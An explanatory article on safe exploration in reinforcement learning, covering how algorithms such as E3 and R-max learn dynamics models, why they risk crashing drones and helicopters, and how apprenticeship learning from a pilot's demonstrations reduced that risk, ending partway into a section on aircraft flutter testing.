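# Catastrophic consequences of aggressive exploration policies used to build accurate dynamics models

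## Why learning how a system behaves can require dangerous actions

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns a task by acting and receiving a numerical score for the results. The agent usually starts out not knowing how its surroundings respond to its actions, so it has to try actions whose results it can't predict. Researchers call this exploration. In a video game, a bad action loses a few points. But an agent that tries to model every response of a drone, a chemical plant or a hospital patient will eventually try inputs that wreck the equipment or seriously harm the patient. The question is when exploration becomes a safety problem, rather than just a matter of how many trials the agent needs.

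### A drone that learns to fly

*Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small drone with four rotors. The drone's *state* is the list of numbers that describes its situation at one moment, in this case its position, velocity and orientation. An *action* is a command, made up here of four numbers that set the total thrust and the rate of turn about each of three axes. The *reward* is the score for each step, which depends partly on where the drone should be along a planned path. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each situation. The drone's policy is a small neural network that takes in the state, the planned path and the recent commands, and outputs the next command.

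A *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard formal setting for such problems, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the drone got there.

The agent does not know those probabilities. Its learned estimate of them is the *dynamics model*: a prediction of what state follows when it takes a given action in a given state. The simplest kind is a table of counts, which Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, write as

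$$\hat{T}(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{n(s, a, s')}{\sum_{s''} n(s, a, s'')}$$

where $n(s, a, s')$ is the number of times the agent saw state $s'$ follow action $a$ in state $s$. If the drone banked hard 20 times at some speed and lost height in 15 of them, the table gives 0.75. For an action the drone has never tried, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Real drones have continuous states, so designers mostly replace the table with a neural network, and a network returns a number for any input at all, whether or not there is any data behind it.

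An *exploitation policy* chooses whatever earns the most reward according to the current dynamics model. For a drone that has only hovered and drifted slowly, that may well mean more hovering. An *exploration policy* chooses states and actions the model predicts badly. One way to get such a policy is to add a bonus to the reward. Moerland and colleagues list a version proportional to $1/(1 + n(s, a))$, where $n(s, a)$ is the number of times the drone has tried action $a$ in state $s$. An action tried 99 times gets a weight of 0.01, and an untried action gets 1. A gentle climb and a full-power dive into the floor get the same bonus if the drone has tried neither.

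### Measuring model uncertainty

Counting tries works for models stored as tables, but other dynamics models need a different measure of *model uncertainty*, meaning ignorance about the dynamics that more data would remove. This doesn't include randomness in the system. A few flights at 5 metres per second would greatly reduce uncertainty about the drone's drag at that speed, but gusts will still push it around no matter how many flights it logs.

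A Gaussian process is a statistical method that, roughly, predicts by averaging all the reasonably smooth curves that fit the data. The spread of those curves is its uncertainty, which is small near measured points and grows farther away. Moerland and colleagues plot an example with three observations, where the prediction is clearly wrong on one side of the graph and the 95% band covers most of the error but not all of it. With ten observations, the predicted curve mostly matches the true one. However, Gaussian processes scale badly to systems with many state variables.

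Neural networks scale better, but a single network tends to be overconfident about inputs unlike its training data, as the survey *World Models* (2026) notes. The usual remedy is to train an ensemble of, say, five networks on the drone's flights, each from different random starting values or on a different sample of the data, and compare their predictions. The predictions are close in conditions where the drone flew often, because all five networks had to fit the same behavior, but they diverge in conditions where it never flew, because no data constrained them. The designer treats large disagreement as high model uncertainty.

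Disagreement between the networks in an ensemble is an imperfect guide to their prediction error. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested an ensemble in a simulator where a pusher moves a T-shaped block, and made the floor slippery partway through. Prediction error rose to 2.79 times its normal level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times. The networks took no account of how the block had responded to earlier pushes, so they all missed the change together. A change in the lighting, which doesn't affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined a published model of a four-legged robot and found that disagreement put the errors in nearly the right order but badly understated their size. At 100 steps ahead, the truth lay within one standard deviation of the prediction 4.6% of the time,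 compared with 68% for a well-calibrated model. Even the ordering can fail on unfamiliar data. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), the correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 on behaviour that resembled the task and 0.027 on random behaviour.

An exploring agent uses this number to find states worth visiting. If its designers are careful, it also uses the number to avoid states where a wrong prediction could be fatal. A number that drops just after the floor turns slippery is a poor basis for a safety limit. But Khan and Šiljak worked in a simulator and Singh used recorded data, so neither study shows how much damage a real robot would do as a result.

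### Why the data has to come from dangerous places

Even a perfect gauge would only tell the drone's designers where the model is ignorant. Somebody still has to collect the missing data.

Vytla, Kalavakolanu and colleagues (2025), in *Dreaming Falcon*, trained two dynamics models of a simulated quadcopter, a plain recurrent network and a model with the equations of rigid-body motion built in. Most of the training data came from hovering, steady flight and programmed oscillations around steady flight. On similar flights, the recurrent network predicted position with a typical error of about 5 centimetres over 128 steps. When the quadcopter went from hovering into forward flight, both models' predictions diverged from the true trajectory, despite the second model's built-in physics, and the team could not train a working policy on them. The team thinks this probably happened because the data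 contained very few such transitions.

Flying the manoeuvres missing from the data would fill the gap, but on a real drone these may be the ones that cause a crash. Ren and colleagues point out that agile quadrotors operate near the limits of stability, where a small deviation can cause catastrophic failure. Their own drone went from a top speed of 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second in about 100 seconds of flight. The system sped up the planned path only as the drone's competence grew, and a penalty in the optimisation held the drone back from its limits.

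Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, develop a theory of this kind of gradual exploration. Their "feasible zone" is a set of state-action pairs from which some policy can keep the system within its safety limits forever. A safe agent collects data only inside the zone, and the zone grows only when the dynamics model improves. For the zone to grow, the dynamics must be continuous in some way, so that a measurement inside it narrows down what can happen just outside. The process ends at an equilibrium, where the zone can't grow any further and data from inside it can no longer improve the model.

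The dynamics beyond that boundary stay uncertain, so a strictly safe learner may have to accept permanent gaps in its model. Filling them requires leaving the safe zone. Yang and colleagues also consider safe exploration almost impossible without a prior model of the environment, because the agent can then discover an unsafe transition only by making it.

None of this matters much if crashes are cheap. Yang and colleagues say that an agent with a high-fidelity simulator doesn't need safe exploration, though such simulators are rare for real robots. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) deliberately crashed a real drone instead. They flew it in random straight lines through 20 indoor environments until it hit something, 11,500 times over about 40 hours of flying, and trained a network on the camera images to judge whether the way ahead was clear. On one office floor,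 the resulting policy flew an average of 54 metres before a collision, compared with 14 for a method that estimated depth from the images. The drone's hulls were cheap and easy to replace, so the team could treat the cost of even a catastrophic failure as negligible.

### What a count of mistakes leaves out

That drone could crash thousands of times because it could take off again each time. In an *ergodic* environment, the agent can get from every state to every other, so it can undo every mistake. A *trap* is a state, or a set of states, that the agent cannot leave and from which good performance is impossible, as the bottom of a lake would be for the drone. A *catastrophe* is harm that later good behaviour cannot repair. The harm need not be large. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, count a crashed robotic vehicle and a serious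 medical error as catastrophes.

The usual measures of learning efficiency can miss the difference. *Regret* is the reward an agent loses by comparison with a stated reference policy, often the best possible one:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( \mathbb{E}[r_t \mid \pi^*] - \mathbb{E}[r_t \mid \pi] \big)$$

Here $R_T$ is the regret after $T$ steps, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\pi^*$ is the reference policy, and $\pi$ is the learning agent's changing policy. Suppose a drone earns 1 point for every step it stays in the air during a 10,000-step test. It crashes at the end of step 100 under the learning agent's policy but never crashes under the reference policy.

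| | Someone resets the drone after 10 steps | Nobody can reset the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 1 | 1 |
| Points earned | 9,990 | 100 |
| Regret | 10 | 9,900 |

(The middle column assumes that the drone flies perfectly after the reset.)

Counting crashes does not distinguish between these two drones. Another common measure, *sample complexity*, is worse. *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018), following Kakade's 2003 work, defines it as the number of steps at which the agent's policy falls short of the best possible value by more than a small margin. "Best possible" here means best from the agent's current state. Once the drone is wrecked, no policy can earn any reward, so anything it does is optimal, and the measure records 9,900 steps without a mistake. The repaired drone flies again and can make more mistakes, so it may well end up with the worse score.

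Regret includes the loss in the table because the reference policy follows its own trajectory, which never reaches the wrecked state. Some versions of regret instead compare the two policies only on the states the agent reached. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an agent stuck forever in a bad state has low regret by that measure.

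Averaging over steps also makes the risk of catastrophe look small. If the drone has a 99.9% chance of surviving each step, its average is close to perfect, but its chance of surviving all 10,000 steps is $0.999^{10000}$, or about 1 in 22,000. For this reason, Plaut, Zhu and Russell score an agent by multiplying its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, rather than adding up its payoffs as the standard approach does.

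Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming either that someone resets the agent periodically or that the agent can recover from any error. Without such an assumption, no algorithm can guarantee high reward. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues give the simplest case, in which an agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know which is which. It cannot try both, because the first choice is permanent. It has also been proven that, under certain conditions, agents that keep trying everything end up destroyed or incapacitated.

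### Harm to the agent, to equipment and to other people

The regret of 10 in the table is correct only if the crash did no harm beyond the ten lost steps. If the drone injured someone as it fell, resetting it would not undo the injury. The table would still show a regret of 10 because the reward measures only what the designers chose to score.

Exploration can harm the agent, equipment or other people, and it matters which. An agent in a trap loses the ability to act or to learn. Equipment can be damaged even when the agent is not. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that a robot can do itself irreversible damage by exceeding its torque limits once, and that too much pressure in a chemical plant can cause an explosion. Other people are harmed when a vehicle hits a pedestrian or a treatment policy prescribes too high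 a dose. A drone crash may involve all three kinds of harm, but they often occur separately. For example, a crash can destroy the airframe while the control software remains intact on a laptop. Gandhi's team paid for its own drone hulls, whereas a passer-by under the flight path has not agreed to bear any of the harm.

### How researchers state the problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) includes safe exploration among its problems and observes that common exploration methods make no attempt to avoid danger. Some occasionally pick a random action, while others, such as R-max, are optimistic about whatever they have not yet explored. The paper suggests that more sophisticated methods, which follow one exploratory plan over many steps, could do more harm than random actions. A drone that receives random commands may mostly jitter on the spot, while one that follows a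 plan to test a long dive will complete the dive.

According to the 2016 paper, engineers often avoided this problem by hard-coding a safeguard, such as a rule that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such a rule is a simple *fallback policy*, a cautious policy, known or assumed to be safe, that takes over when the exploring policy might cause harm. Hard-coded rules work as long as only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. Designers probably could not list everything that might go wrong with an agent that runs a power grid.

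Researchers now treat safety as a constraint. Kushwaha and colleagues define the goal of safe reinforcement learning as maximising reward while meeting safety constraints "during training and deployment". The agent maximises its expected reward $J(\pi)$ subject to $J_c(\pi) \le d$, where $J_c$ is the expected total of some cost, such as damage, and $d$ is a limit. A limit on expected cost still permits occasional crashes, so where even one violation is unacceptable, designers require the constraint to hold at every step.

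That definition is hardest to meet during training. Kushwaha and colleagues say that most of the theory concerns the agent's final policy. Yang and colleagues distinguish safe exploration by its requirement that every policy used during training also be safe. Guaranteeing this typically requires extra assumptions, such as a safe policy to start from. It also limits the data the agent can collect. A safeguard that blocks dangerous actions keeps the agent out of some parts of the state space, so its dynamics model gets no direct evidence about them.

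## The Stanford helicopter and the algorithms that must visit every state

Two algorithms from 2002, E3 and R-max, keep sending an agent back to states it has not yet measured well, whereas a safeguard keeps it away from unfamiliar states. Both came with proofs that the agent would do almost as well as possible after a manageable number of steps. Three years later, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, who were working on a self-flying model helicopter at Stanford University, called this family of algorithms the state of the art and explained why it was impractical for a helicopter.

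### How E3 works

Most earlier proofs about learning in general MDPs showed only that an agent would find the best policy in the limit, after trying every action in every state infinitely often. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) wanted to bound the number of steps learning takes for an agent that acts continuously without being reset. Their algorithm is called E³, short for Explicit Explore or Exploit.

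E3 keeps a table of counts as its dynamics model and divides states into known and unknown. A state becomes known once the agent has tried every available action there at least $m_{\text{known}}$ times, where

$$m_{\text{known}} = O\!\left( \left(\frac{N T G}{\varepsilon}\right)^{4} \mathrm{Var}_{\max} \log\frac{1}{\delta} \right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of states, $T$ is how many steps ahead the agent plans, $G$ is the largest possible return over those steps, $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall in return the designer will tolerate, $\mathrm{Var}_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the rewards, and $\delta$ is the acceptable probability that the whole procedure fails. The $O$ omits a constant factor. Because of the fourth power, doubling the number of states multiplies the threshold by 16.

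The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. In an unknown state, it takes whichever action it has tried least often there. Kearns and Singh call this balanced wandering.
2. When a state reaches the threshold, it joins the known set. This can't take forever, because the agent has only $N$ states to wander through, and after $N(m_{\text{known}} - 1) + 1$ steps of wandering at least one of them must have reached the threshold.
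3. On arriving in a known state, the agent builds a reduced MDP. It contains the known states, with their estimated transitions, and one extra state that stands for everything unknown. Any transition out of the known set leads to the extra state and stays there.
4. It computes two policies for the reduced MDP. The exploitation policy earns as much reward as it can, with the extra state paying nothing. For the exploration policy, the agent changes the rewards so that only the extra state pays, and finds the policy most likely to get there within $T$ steps.
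5. If the exploitation policy's predicted return is close enough to the best possible, the agent follows it for $T$ steps. Otherwise it follows the exploration policy, and starts wandering again as soon as it reaches an unknown state.

The proof depends on the Explore or Exploit Lemma. If the best policy for the real environment earns nearly all of its reward inside the known states, the agent can find a policy that is nearly as good, because its model of those states is accurate. Otherwise, the best policy must leave the known states with reasonable probability, and the agent can find a policy that leaves them too. More exactly, for any shortfall $\alpha$, either some policy inside the known set comes within $\alpha$ of the best return, or some policy escapes the known set within $T$ steps with probability greater than $\alpha / G$. So in every block of $T$ steps, the agent either earns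 a near-optimal return or has a decent chance of learning something new, and the amount it can learn is limited.

### How R-max works

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) prove a similar guarantee for *R-max*, which does not explicitly choose between two policies. They wrote the algorithm for games against an opponent, and an ordinary MDP is the special case in which the opponent has only one move.

The agent starts with a false, extremely optimistic dynamics model. In this model, every action in every state yields the maximum reward, $R_{\max}$, and leads to an imaginary state where every action yields $R_{\max}$ forever. The agent computes the best $T$-step policy for the model and follows it. Once it has tried an action in some state often enough, it marks that state-action pair as known, replaces the optimistic prediction with the frequencies it has observed, and plans again.

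This model makes unknown pairs so attractive that the best policy usually leads to them. When it doesn't, the known states, whose behavior the agent predicts accurately, must yield about as much reward as the imaginary one. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that over any $T$ steps the agent either earns a reward within $\alpha$ of the optimum or has at least an $\alpha / R_{\max}$ chance of trying an unknown pair.

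An R-max agent can therefore choose to repeat a crash. It records the reward for a state-action pair the first time it tries it, but it does not correct its prediction of what comes next until the pair reaches the threshold. Suppose the maximum reward is 1 and the agent plans 50 steps ahead. It can hover for 0.9 points a step, and it has once tried a command that wrecked the helicopter and earned 0. Its model still predicts that the command leads to the imaginary state, so a plan to repeat it is worth 0 + 49 = 49 points, while hovering is worth 45. If someone repaired the helicopter after each crash, the agent would keep wrecking it until the count reached the threshold.

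In most cases the threshold is $(4NTR_{\max}/\varepsilon)^3 + 1$. For a toy problem with 10 states, a 10-step horizon, a maximum reward of 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 64 billion tries of each pair. Later analyses reduced the requirement considerably. Kearns and Singh say their own bounds are far too large to use as they stand, and nobody proposed running either algorithm with the thresholds from the proofs.

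### Why the guarantees send the agent everywhere

With probability at least $1 - \delta$, either algorithm achieves an average reward close to the best of any policy that reaches its long-run average within about $T$ steps. The number of steps the algorithm needs is polynomial in $N$, $T$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$.

The guarantee is relative to the best possible policy, so the agent has to explore almost everywhere. An untried action in even one state might lead to a higher reward than any the agent has seen. Data from other states can't rule this out, because the proofs don't rely on any similarity between states. The agent has to try the action or establish that it can't reach that state in a reasonable time.

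Kearns and Singh stress that E3 learns a complete model only in the worst case and may stop exploring long before then. This is fair, but E3 can stop early only if the designer gives it the best achievable return in advance, so that it can detect when it is close. Without that number, their basic version explores every state it can reach in a reasonable time before it starts exploiting what it has learned. They also suggest a milder version in which the probability of exploring shrinks over time, for example as $1/t$ after $t$ actions, but never reaches zero.

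Even an agent that stops early must first make some states known, which means trying every action in them. If a helicopter has ten possible commands in a hover and one of them tears the rotor apart, an agent using balanced wandering will try that command by its tenth visit to the hovering state, before it has planned any trip to an unfamiliar state.

Neither proof covers an agent that can destroy itself, and both pairs of authors say so. Kearns and Singh carry out their main analysis for environments where the long-run return doesn't depend on where the agent starts. There, an agent can make up for what they call its "youthful mistakes", because a bad start has little effect on a long enough average. For other environments, they weaken the target to the return a policy gets from its *worst* starting state. If one of the states is a wreck that gives no reward forever, every policy's return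 from there is zero, so the target is zero and even an agent that crashes on its first flight meets it.

Brafman and Tennenholtz use the same worst-state target, because an agent without prior knowledge can't tell a good first action from a ruinous one until it has tried both. They conclude that the agent can learn to act well only in states it can revisit often enough. They believe their results are mainly of interest in ergodic environments, and the environment of a helicopter that can crash isn't ergodic.

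### How many trials it takes to know a crash

Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound that shows how quickly the trials add up for one state-action pair. Suppose that an action has $k$ possible outcomes, and that the agent estimates their probabilities from the frequencies it observes. For the estimate to be within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, and to stay there as more data comes in, with probability $1 - \delta$, it suffices to have

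$$n \ge \frac{k^2}{4\varepsilon^2} \log \frac{k^2}{\delta \varepsilon}$$

trials. The error here is the *variational distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities. With two outcomes, such as "still flying" and "crashed", it is just the error in the estimated probability of a crash.

For an error of 0.05 and a failure probability of 0.05, the first factor is $4 / (4 \times 0.0025) = 400$ and the second is $\log 1600 \approx 7.38$, so the bound is about 2,950 trials. That many trials are easy to run in a simulator or a board game. With real helicopters, an action that crashes one time in ten would wreck about 295 of them, and an action that always crashes would wreck about 2,950. With ten possible outcomes instead of two, the bound rises to about 106,000 trials.

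However, the bound is sufficient but not necessary. If the agent needs a good estimate only at one fixed moment, Hoeffding's inequality reduces the number of trials from 2,950 to 738. An agent that only has to decide whether to avoid the action needs far fewer. If the chance of a crash were 5% or lower, the first two trials would both end in crashes at most once in 400 times. An engineer who knows some physics may not need to try the action at all. The large numbers come from requiring accurate probabilities for every pair without prior knowledge.

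For a helicopter, though, the difference between 2,950 and 738 hardly matters. A better bound or algorithm might well cut the number of trials by a factor of a hundred, but the agent would still need the first one. Crashing a drone with a cheap, replaceable hull does little harm, but the first helicopter crash may destroy the only helicopter or injure someone.

### The first crash

Abbeel and Ng argue that E3 and its relatives are unacceptable for many real systems because they aggressively explore the whole state space, including the parts where the helicopter crashes. In a footnote, they describe their project's first crash, which had a similar cause. A human pilot was exploring the boundaries of the flight envelope, the range of speeds, attitudes and manoeuvres that an aircraft can withstand, by moving the control sticks through their extreme ranges. This overstrained the rotor head, the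 assembly that holds the blades, and it broke up in mid-air.

The story is limited as evidence against E3, because it is a single incident and no algorithm was flying. But in one respect, having a human pilot strengthens the point. The pilot presumably wanted to bring the helicopter home and had a feel for how much it could take, while an E3 exploration policy gets no reward for staying in the air. The cause of the crash also points to a gap in the team's later dynamics models, which described the helicopter by its position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation. None of these measures the strain on a rotor head, so an agent with such a model could push the helicopter to the breaking point while every number in its state looked normal.

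Their second example is a hypothetical chemical plant, where they write that policies generated by E3 "may well cause an explosion in the plant". Neither example involves an actual run of E3, and this work does not report anyone trying it on the helicopter. The following year, *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, by Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, made the stronger claim that exploration policies "would invariably lead to crashes", because they are not even designed to fly well. This is also a prediction, although a pretty safe one, since a helicopter crashes without active control.

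### Learning from a teacher's flights

Abbeel and Ng proposed to start from a demonstration instead. Their setting is called *apprenticeship learning*, in which a teacher, such as a human pilot, shows the agent the task before it begins. The procedure is a loop:

1. The teacher performs the task a number of times, and the team records the states and actions.
2. The agent fits a dynamics model to all the data collected so far, and computes the best policy it can find under that model.
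3. The team tests this policy on the real system. If it does about as well as the teacher, the procedure stops. Otherwise, the data from the failed test goes into the training set, and the agent returns to step 2.

Every policy the agent flies is an exploitation policy. Abbeel and Ng note that control engineers already did something similar by hand. When a controller worked in simulation but failed in reality, the engineers adjusted the simulator until it predicted the failure. Abbeel and Ng also give a commercial argument unrelated to safety. A client who pays for each experiment would rather hear that the next one is a serious attempt to solve the problem than another round of data gathering.

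This needs proof because an agent that never sets out to explore could repeat the same mistake forever or keep making new ones. Abbeel and Ng rule this out using a result called the *Simulation Lemma*, which Kearns and Singh also prove in a slightly different form.

Let $M$ be the real MDP and $\hat{M}$ the agent's version of it, which differs only in its transition probabilities. Each trial lasts $H$ steps, and no step pays more than $R_{\max}$. Suppose there is some set of state-action pairs for which the learned transition probabilities are within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones, and that a policy $\pi$ stays inside this set for a whole trial with probability at least $1 - \eta$. Then

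$$\left| U_M(\pi) - U_{\hat{M}}(\pi) \right| \le H^2 \varepsilon R_{\max} + \eta H R_{\max}$$

where $U$ is the expected total reward of the policy. For example, with 100 steps, a maximum reward of 1, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the model's estimate of the policy's total reward is off by at most 2 points out of 100.

To judge a policy accurately, then, the agent only needs an accurate model of the places where that policy goes. It can know nothing at all about the rest. E3 uses the lemma to show that a well-measured set of known states is good enough for planning. Abbeel and Ng use it to get rid of the exploration policy, in an argument that goes roughly like this:

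- After enough demonstrations, the model is accurate wherever the teacher usually goes. By the lemma, it gives roughly the right value for the teacher's policy. Abbeel and Ng show that this remains true in every later round, whatever data the agent adds.
- The agent picks the policy with the highest value under the model. It could have picked the teacher's, so its choice must look at least as good as the teacher's.
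- If this policy does clearly worse than the teacher in the real test, the model must have overrated it.
- By the lemma, a model can overrate a policy this badly only if the policy has a real chance of visiting pairs that the model predicts poorly.
- The test flight therefore tends to collect data exactly where the model was wrong. Each pair can absorb only a limited number of such visits before its estimate becomes accurate, so the number of failed rounds is limited too.

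The number of rounds is polynomial in the size of the problem. The theorem also covers continuous systems in which the next state is a linear function of the controls and of some features of the current state, plus noise. These systems have infinitely many states, so the proof can't rely on a simple count. It shows instead that if the loop kept going, visits to badly predicted states would have to accumulate faster than the mathematics of linear regression allows.

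So the agent explores only by accident. It visits unfamiliar states when it wrongly expects to do well there, and it has no reason to visit ones that look useless for the task. An agent learning to hover would probably never find out what a full-power dive does, and it doesn't need to know that to hover well.

For a toy problem with 10 states, 2 actions, 10-step trials and a maximum reward of 1, the theorem's bound is about 17 trillion demonstrations, which suffice to come within 1 point of the teacher with a 5% chance of failure. This is no more practical than R-max's 64 billion tries of each state-action pair. But the demonstrations are ordinary flights by a competent pilot, whereas R-max's tries include every crash that the agent can reach.

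### Five minutes of data

In practice, the team needed very little data. The helicopter in the 2006 paper was a competition-class radio-controlled model, about 1.4 metres long and weighing about 6 kilograms. The team wanted it to fly four aerobatic manoeuvres. In a flip, the helicopter turns head over heels on the spot and must reverse its rotor thrust while upside down to regain the height it has lost. A roll is the same manoeuvre done sideways. In the two funnels, the helicopter flies sideways around a circle, with its nose towards the centre in one and its tail towards the centre in the other, and tilts so steeply that its body traces a funnel.

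For flips and rolls, the pilot flew for five minutes and performed frequency sweeps, moving each of the four controls back and forth at a range of speeds. Control engineers call deliberately varying the inputs like this *excitation*, and they often keep it small. The first model was good enough to fly both manoeuvres. For the funnels, the pilot also demonstrated the manoeuvre, and the team needed two more iterations. Abbeel and colleagues report that they never needed more than three iterations.

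The flips are surprising because the training data contained no upside-down flight. The sensors were much less accurate when the helicopter was inverted, so the team collected only upright data. The model could still predict inverted flight because its equations built in the fact that the forces on a helicopter other than gravity, measured relative to its own body, don't depend on which way up it is. With a table of visit counts, every inverted state would have been unknown, and E3 would have planned flights to reach them. The built-in physics made those dangerous experiments unnecessary. It doesn't always help this much, as the simulated quadcopter that failed to get from hovering into forward flight shows.

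A frequency sweep is still exploration. It deliberately tests how the helicopter responds, much like what the pilot was doing when the rotor head broke, and the two presumably differed only in degree. The procedure leaves the most dangerous exploration to a person who has some idea of where the limits are, before the agent takes over. It gives the agent no way to ask for help if it later reaches a state the pilot never visited.

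### Only as good as the teacher

The theorem guarantees that the final policy will be at most slightly worse than the teacher's. This is a much weaker guarantee than E3's, which compares the agent with the best possible policy. The teacher doesn't have to be good, though. Abbeel and Ng point out that the proof only requires the first model to be accurate for at least one good policy, so even bad demonstrations are enough if they pass through the right states. But if the best way to fly a manoeuvre runs through states that no demonstration visited, and the model wrongly predicts poor results there, the agent will never try it and so never correct the model's error.

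The helicopter often did better than the guarantee. In the tail-in funnel it flew twelve circuits with a typical position error of 1.5 metres, while expert pilots could keep that up for one or two circuits at most. *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) describes whole airshows of consecutive stunts, and the expert pilot agreed that the computer flew them better than he had in his demonstrations. This is partly because people know what they want to do more precisely than they can do it. The 2010 system took about ten imperfect demonstrations, kept the better ones, and estimated the flight path the pilot had been aiming for, which the helicopter then flew more consistently than he had.

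A second limit is that the proof assumes the true dynamics belong to the class of models the agent can learn, so that with enough data the model becomes correct. Abbeel and colleagues wrote in 2010 that this was "highly unlikely to hold true" for their helicopter, since the model ignores the air that the rotor stirs up, among other things. The loop worked anyway, and on the first airshow, adding data from the computer's own flights cut the position error from 3.29 to 1.75 metres.

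The loop worked less well in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012), which tested it in a helicopter simulator from the Stanford project, with dynamics that the learned linear models could not fully capture. In the hovering task, the policy improved at first, then plateaued. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to a lack of exploration data. The expert's demonstrations enter only in the first round, so the agent's own flights gradually outnumber them, and the model fits good flights badly because most of its data come from mediocre ones. They instead draw half of each round's new data from an exploration distribution and half from the current policy. With this change, the agent performed well in every setting they tried and eventually beat the expert controller at hovering.

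Exploration is much less aggressive here than in E3. In Ross and Bagnell's theory, the best exploration distribution covers the states that a near-optimal policy visits. In their experiments, they explored with the expert controller, the same controller with a little noise, or small random deviations from the desired path. They accept that the agent can't be expected to match a policy that spends most of its time in states with little data. The agent collects its extra data near the flight path and doesn't try to explore the rest of the state space.

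Without a teacher, an agent still has to explore to find a near-optimal policy. Bossens and Bishop (2021), in *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)*, try to make this safe by adding a third policy, "escape", to E3. The designer sets a budget, the usual limit on total expected cost. When the agent is among unknown states and risks going over budget, the escape policy returns it to known states as fast as possible. The agent plans for the worst dynamics consistent with its data and prior knowledge. Bossens and Bishop prove that, with high probability, it stays within the budget throughout learning and finds a near-optimal policy within that budget in polynomial time.

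This is an improvement for harms that add up, such as wear and tear, but its assumptions limit its use for crashes. The proof requires that the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited expected number of steps, which excludes states it can't leave. The budget must also be at least as large as the harm from the worst single action, so that the agent can always take one step without exceeding it. If that action destroys the helicopter, the budget must allow for the loss of a helicopter from the start.

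### Are exploitation policies really safer?

Abbeel and Ng's case for their loop depends on the claim, which they do not prove, that exploitation policies "tend to be more benign" in practice. They therefore believe the loop is much safer to try on a helicopter. Their theorem limits the number of failed test flights, but not how bad each one can be. A policy that crashes the helicopter counts as one failed round, just like a policy that drifts a metre off course, and the proof assumes that the helicopter is still available for the next round.

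There is good reason to expect the claim to be true. Unlike an exploration policy, a policy optimized to fly well avoids anything the model predicts will end in a crash, and after a pilot's demonstration, the model is likely to get the basics right. As evidence, they report that none of the exploitation policies they had used, "out of many dozens", ever deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth as the pilot had done before the rotor head broke. If "many dozens" means about 60, and each policy was an independent draw, zero cases is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The evidence also covers only one kind of dangerous behaviour.

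There is also reason to doubt it, because an agent that searches for the policy with the highest predicted reward will tend to find places where the prediction is too high. Ross and Bagnell describe how this happens when a model learns only from an expert's flights. The model may make regions with little data look much better than they are, which draws the new policy towards them. In the worst case, the new policy can be arbitrarily worse than the one that supplied the data. *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, a short commentary on the conference talk about the 2005 paper, raises the related worry that the method computes an approximately optimal policy for an approximately correct model, so errors in the policy add to errors in the model. Abbeel and Ng's loop corrects such errors only after a test flight reveals them, and the helicopter may crash during that flight.

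The team's later experience was mixed. In 2006 Abbeel and colleagues reported that their first controllers, which were exploitation policies, were unstable on the real helicopter because they tended to switch the controls rapidly between high and low values. This behaviour sounds close to what the pilot did before the first crash, although the paper mentions only poor flight performance. The team fixed the instability by adding a penalty for sudden changes in the controls. They also tried an algorithm that inferred from the pilot's flights how to weigh the parts of the reward, such as position error against smoothness. Many of the weights it produced were unsafe to fly, so the team chose the weights by hand.

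People therefore provided much of the safety. They tested each controller in simulation before it flew and rewrote the reward when it behaved badly. In the 2010 system, a safety pilot stood by with a transmitter during autonomous flights, and the computer's commands reached the helicopter only while the pilot held down a switch.

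## Aircraft flutter tests in the 1930s and after

Test crews were exploring the edges of the flight envelope decades before algorithms did. In the 1930s, they needed to know the airspeed at which each new aircraft's wings or tail would start to *flutter*, or vibrate uncontrollably. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) describes flutter as an unstable oscillation caused by the interaction of air forces with a structure's elasticity and inertia, and says that it often breaks the structure. Fast aircraft are the most vulnerable, but home-built aircraft have fluttered at 55 miles per hour.

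A wing can bend up and down and twist, and each motion has its own natural frequency. As the aircraft speeds up, the air shifts these frequencies until the two motions merge into one, according to the teaching site Exploring Structural Dynamics. The twisting then changes the lift at the right moments to push the bending further. At lower speeds, the air and the structure take energy out of any vibration, an effect called *damping*. Above the flutter speed, the air adds energy faster than damping removes it.

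The damping ratio $\zeta$ measures how quickly a vibration dies away. When it is small, a vibration that starts with amplitude $x_0$ has the following amplitude after $n$ cycles:

$$x_n = x_0\, e^{-2\pi \zeta n}$$

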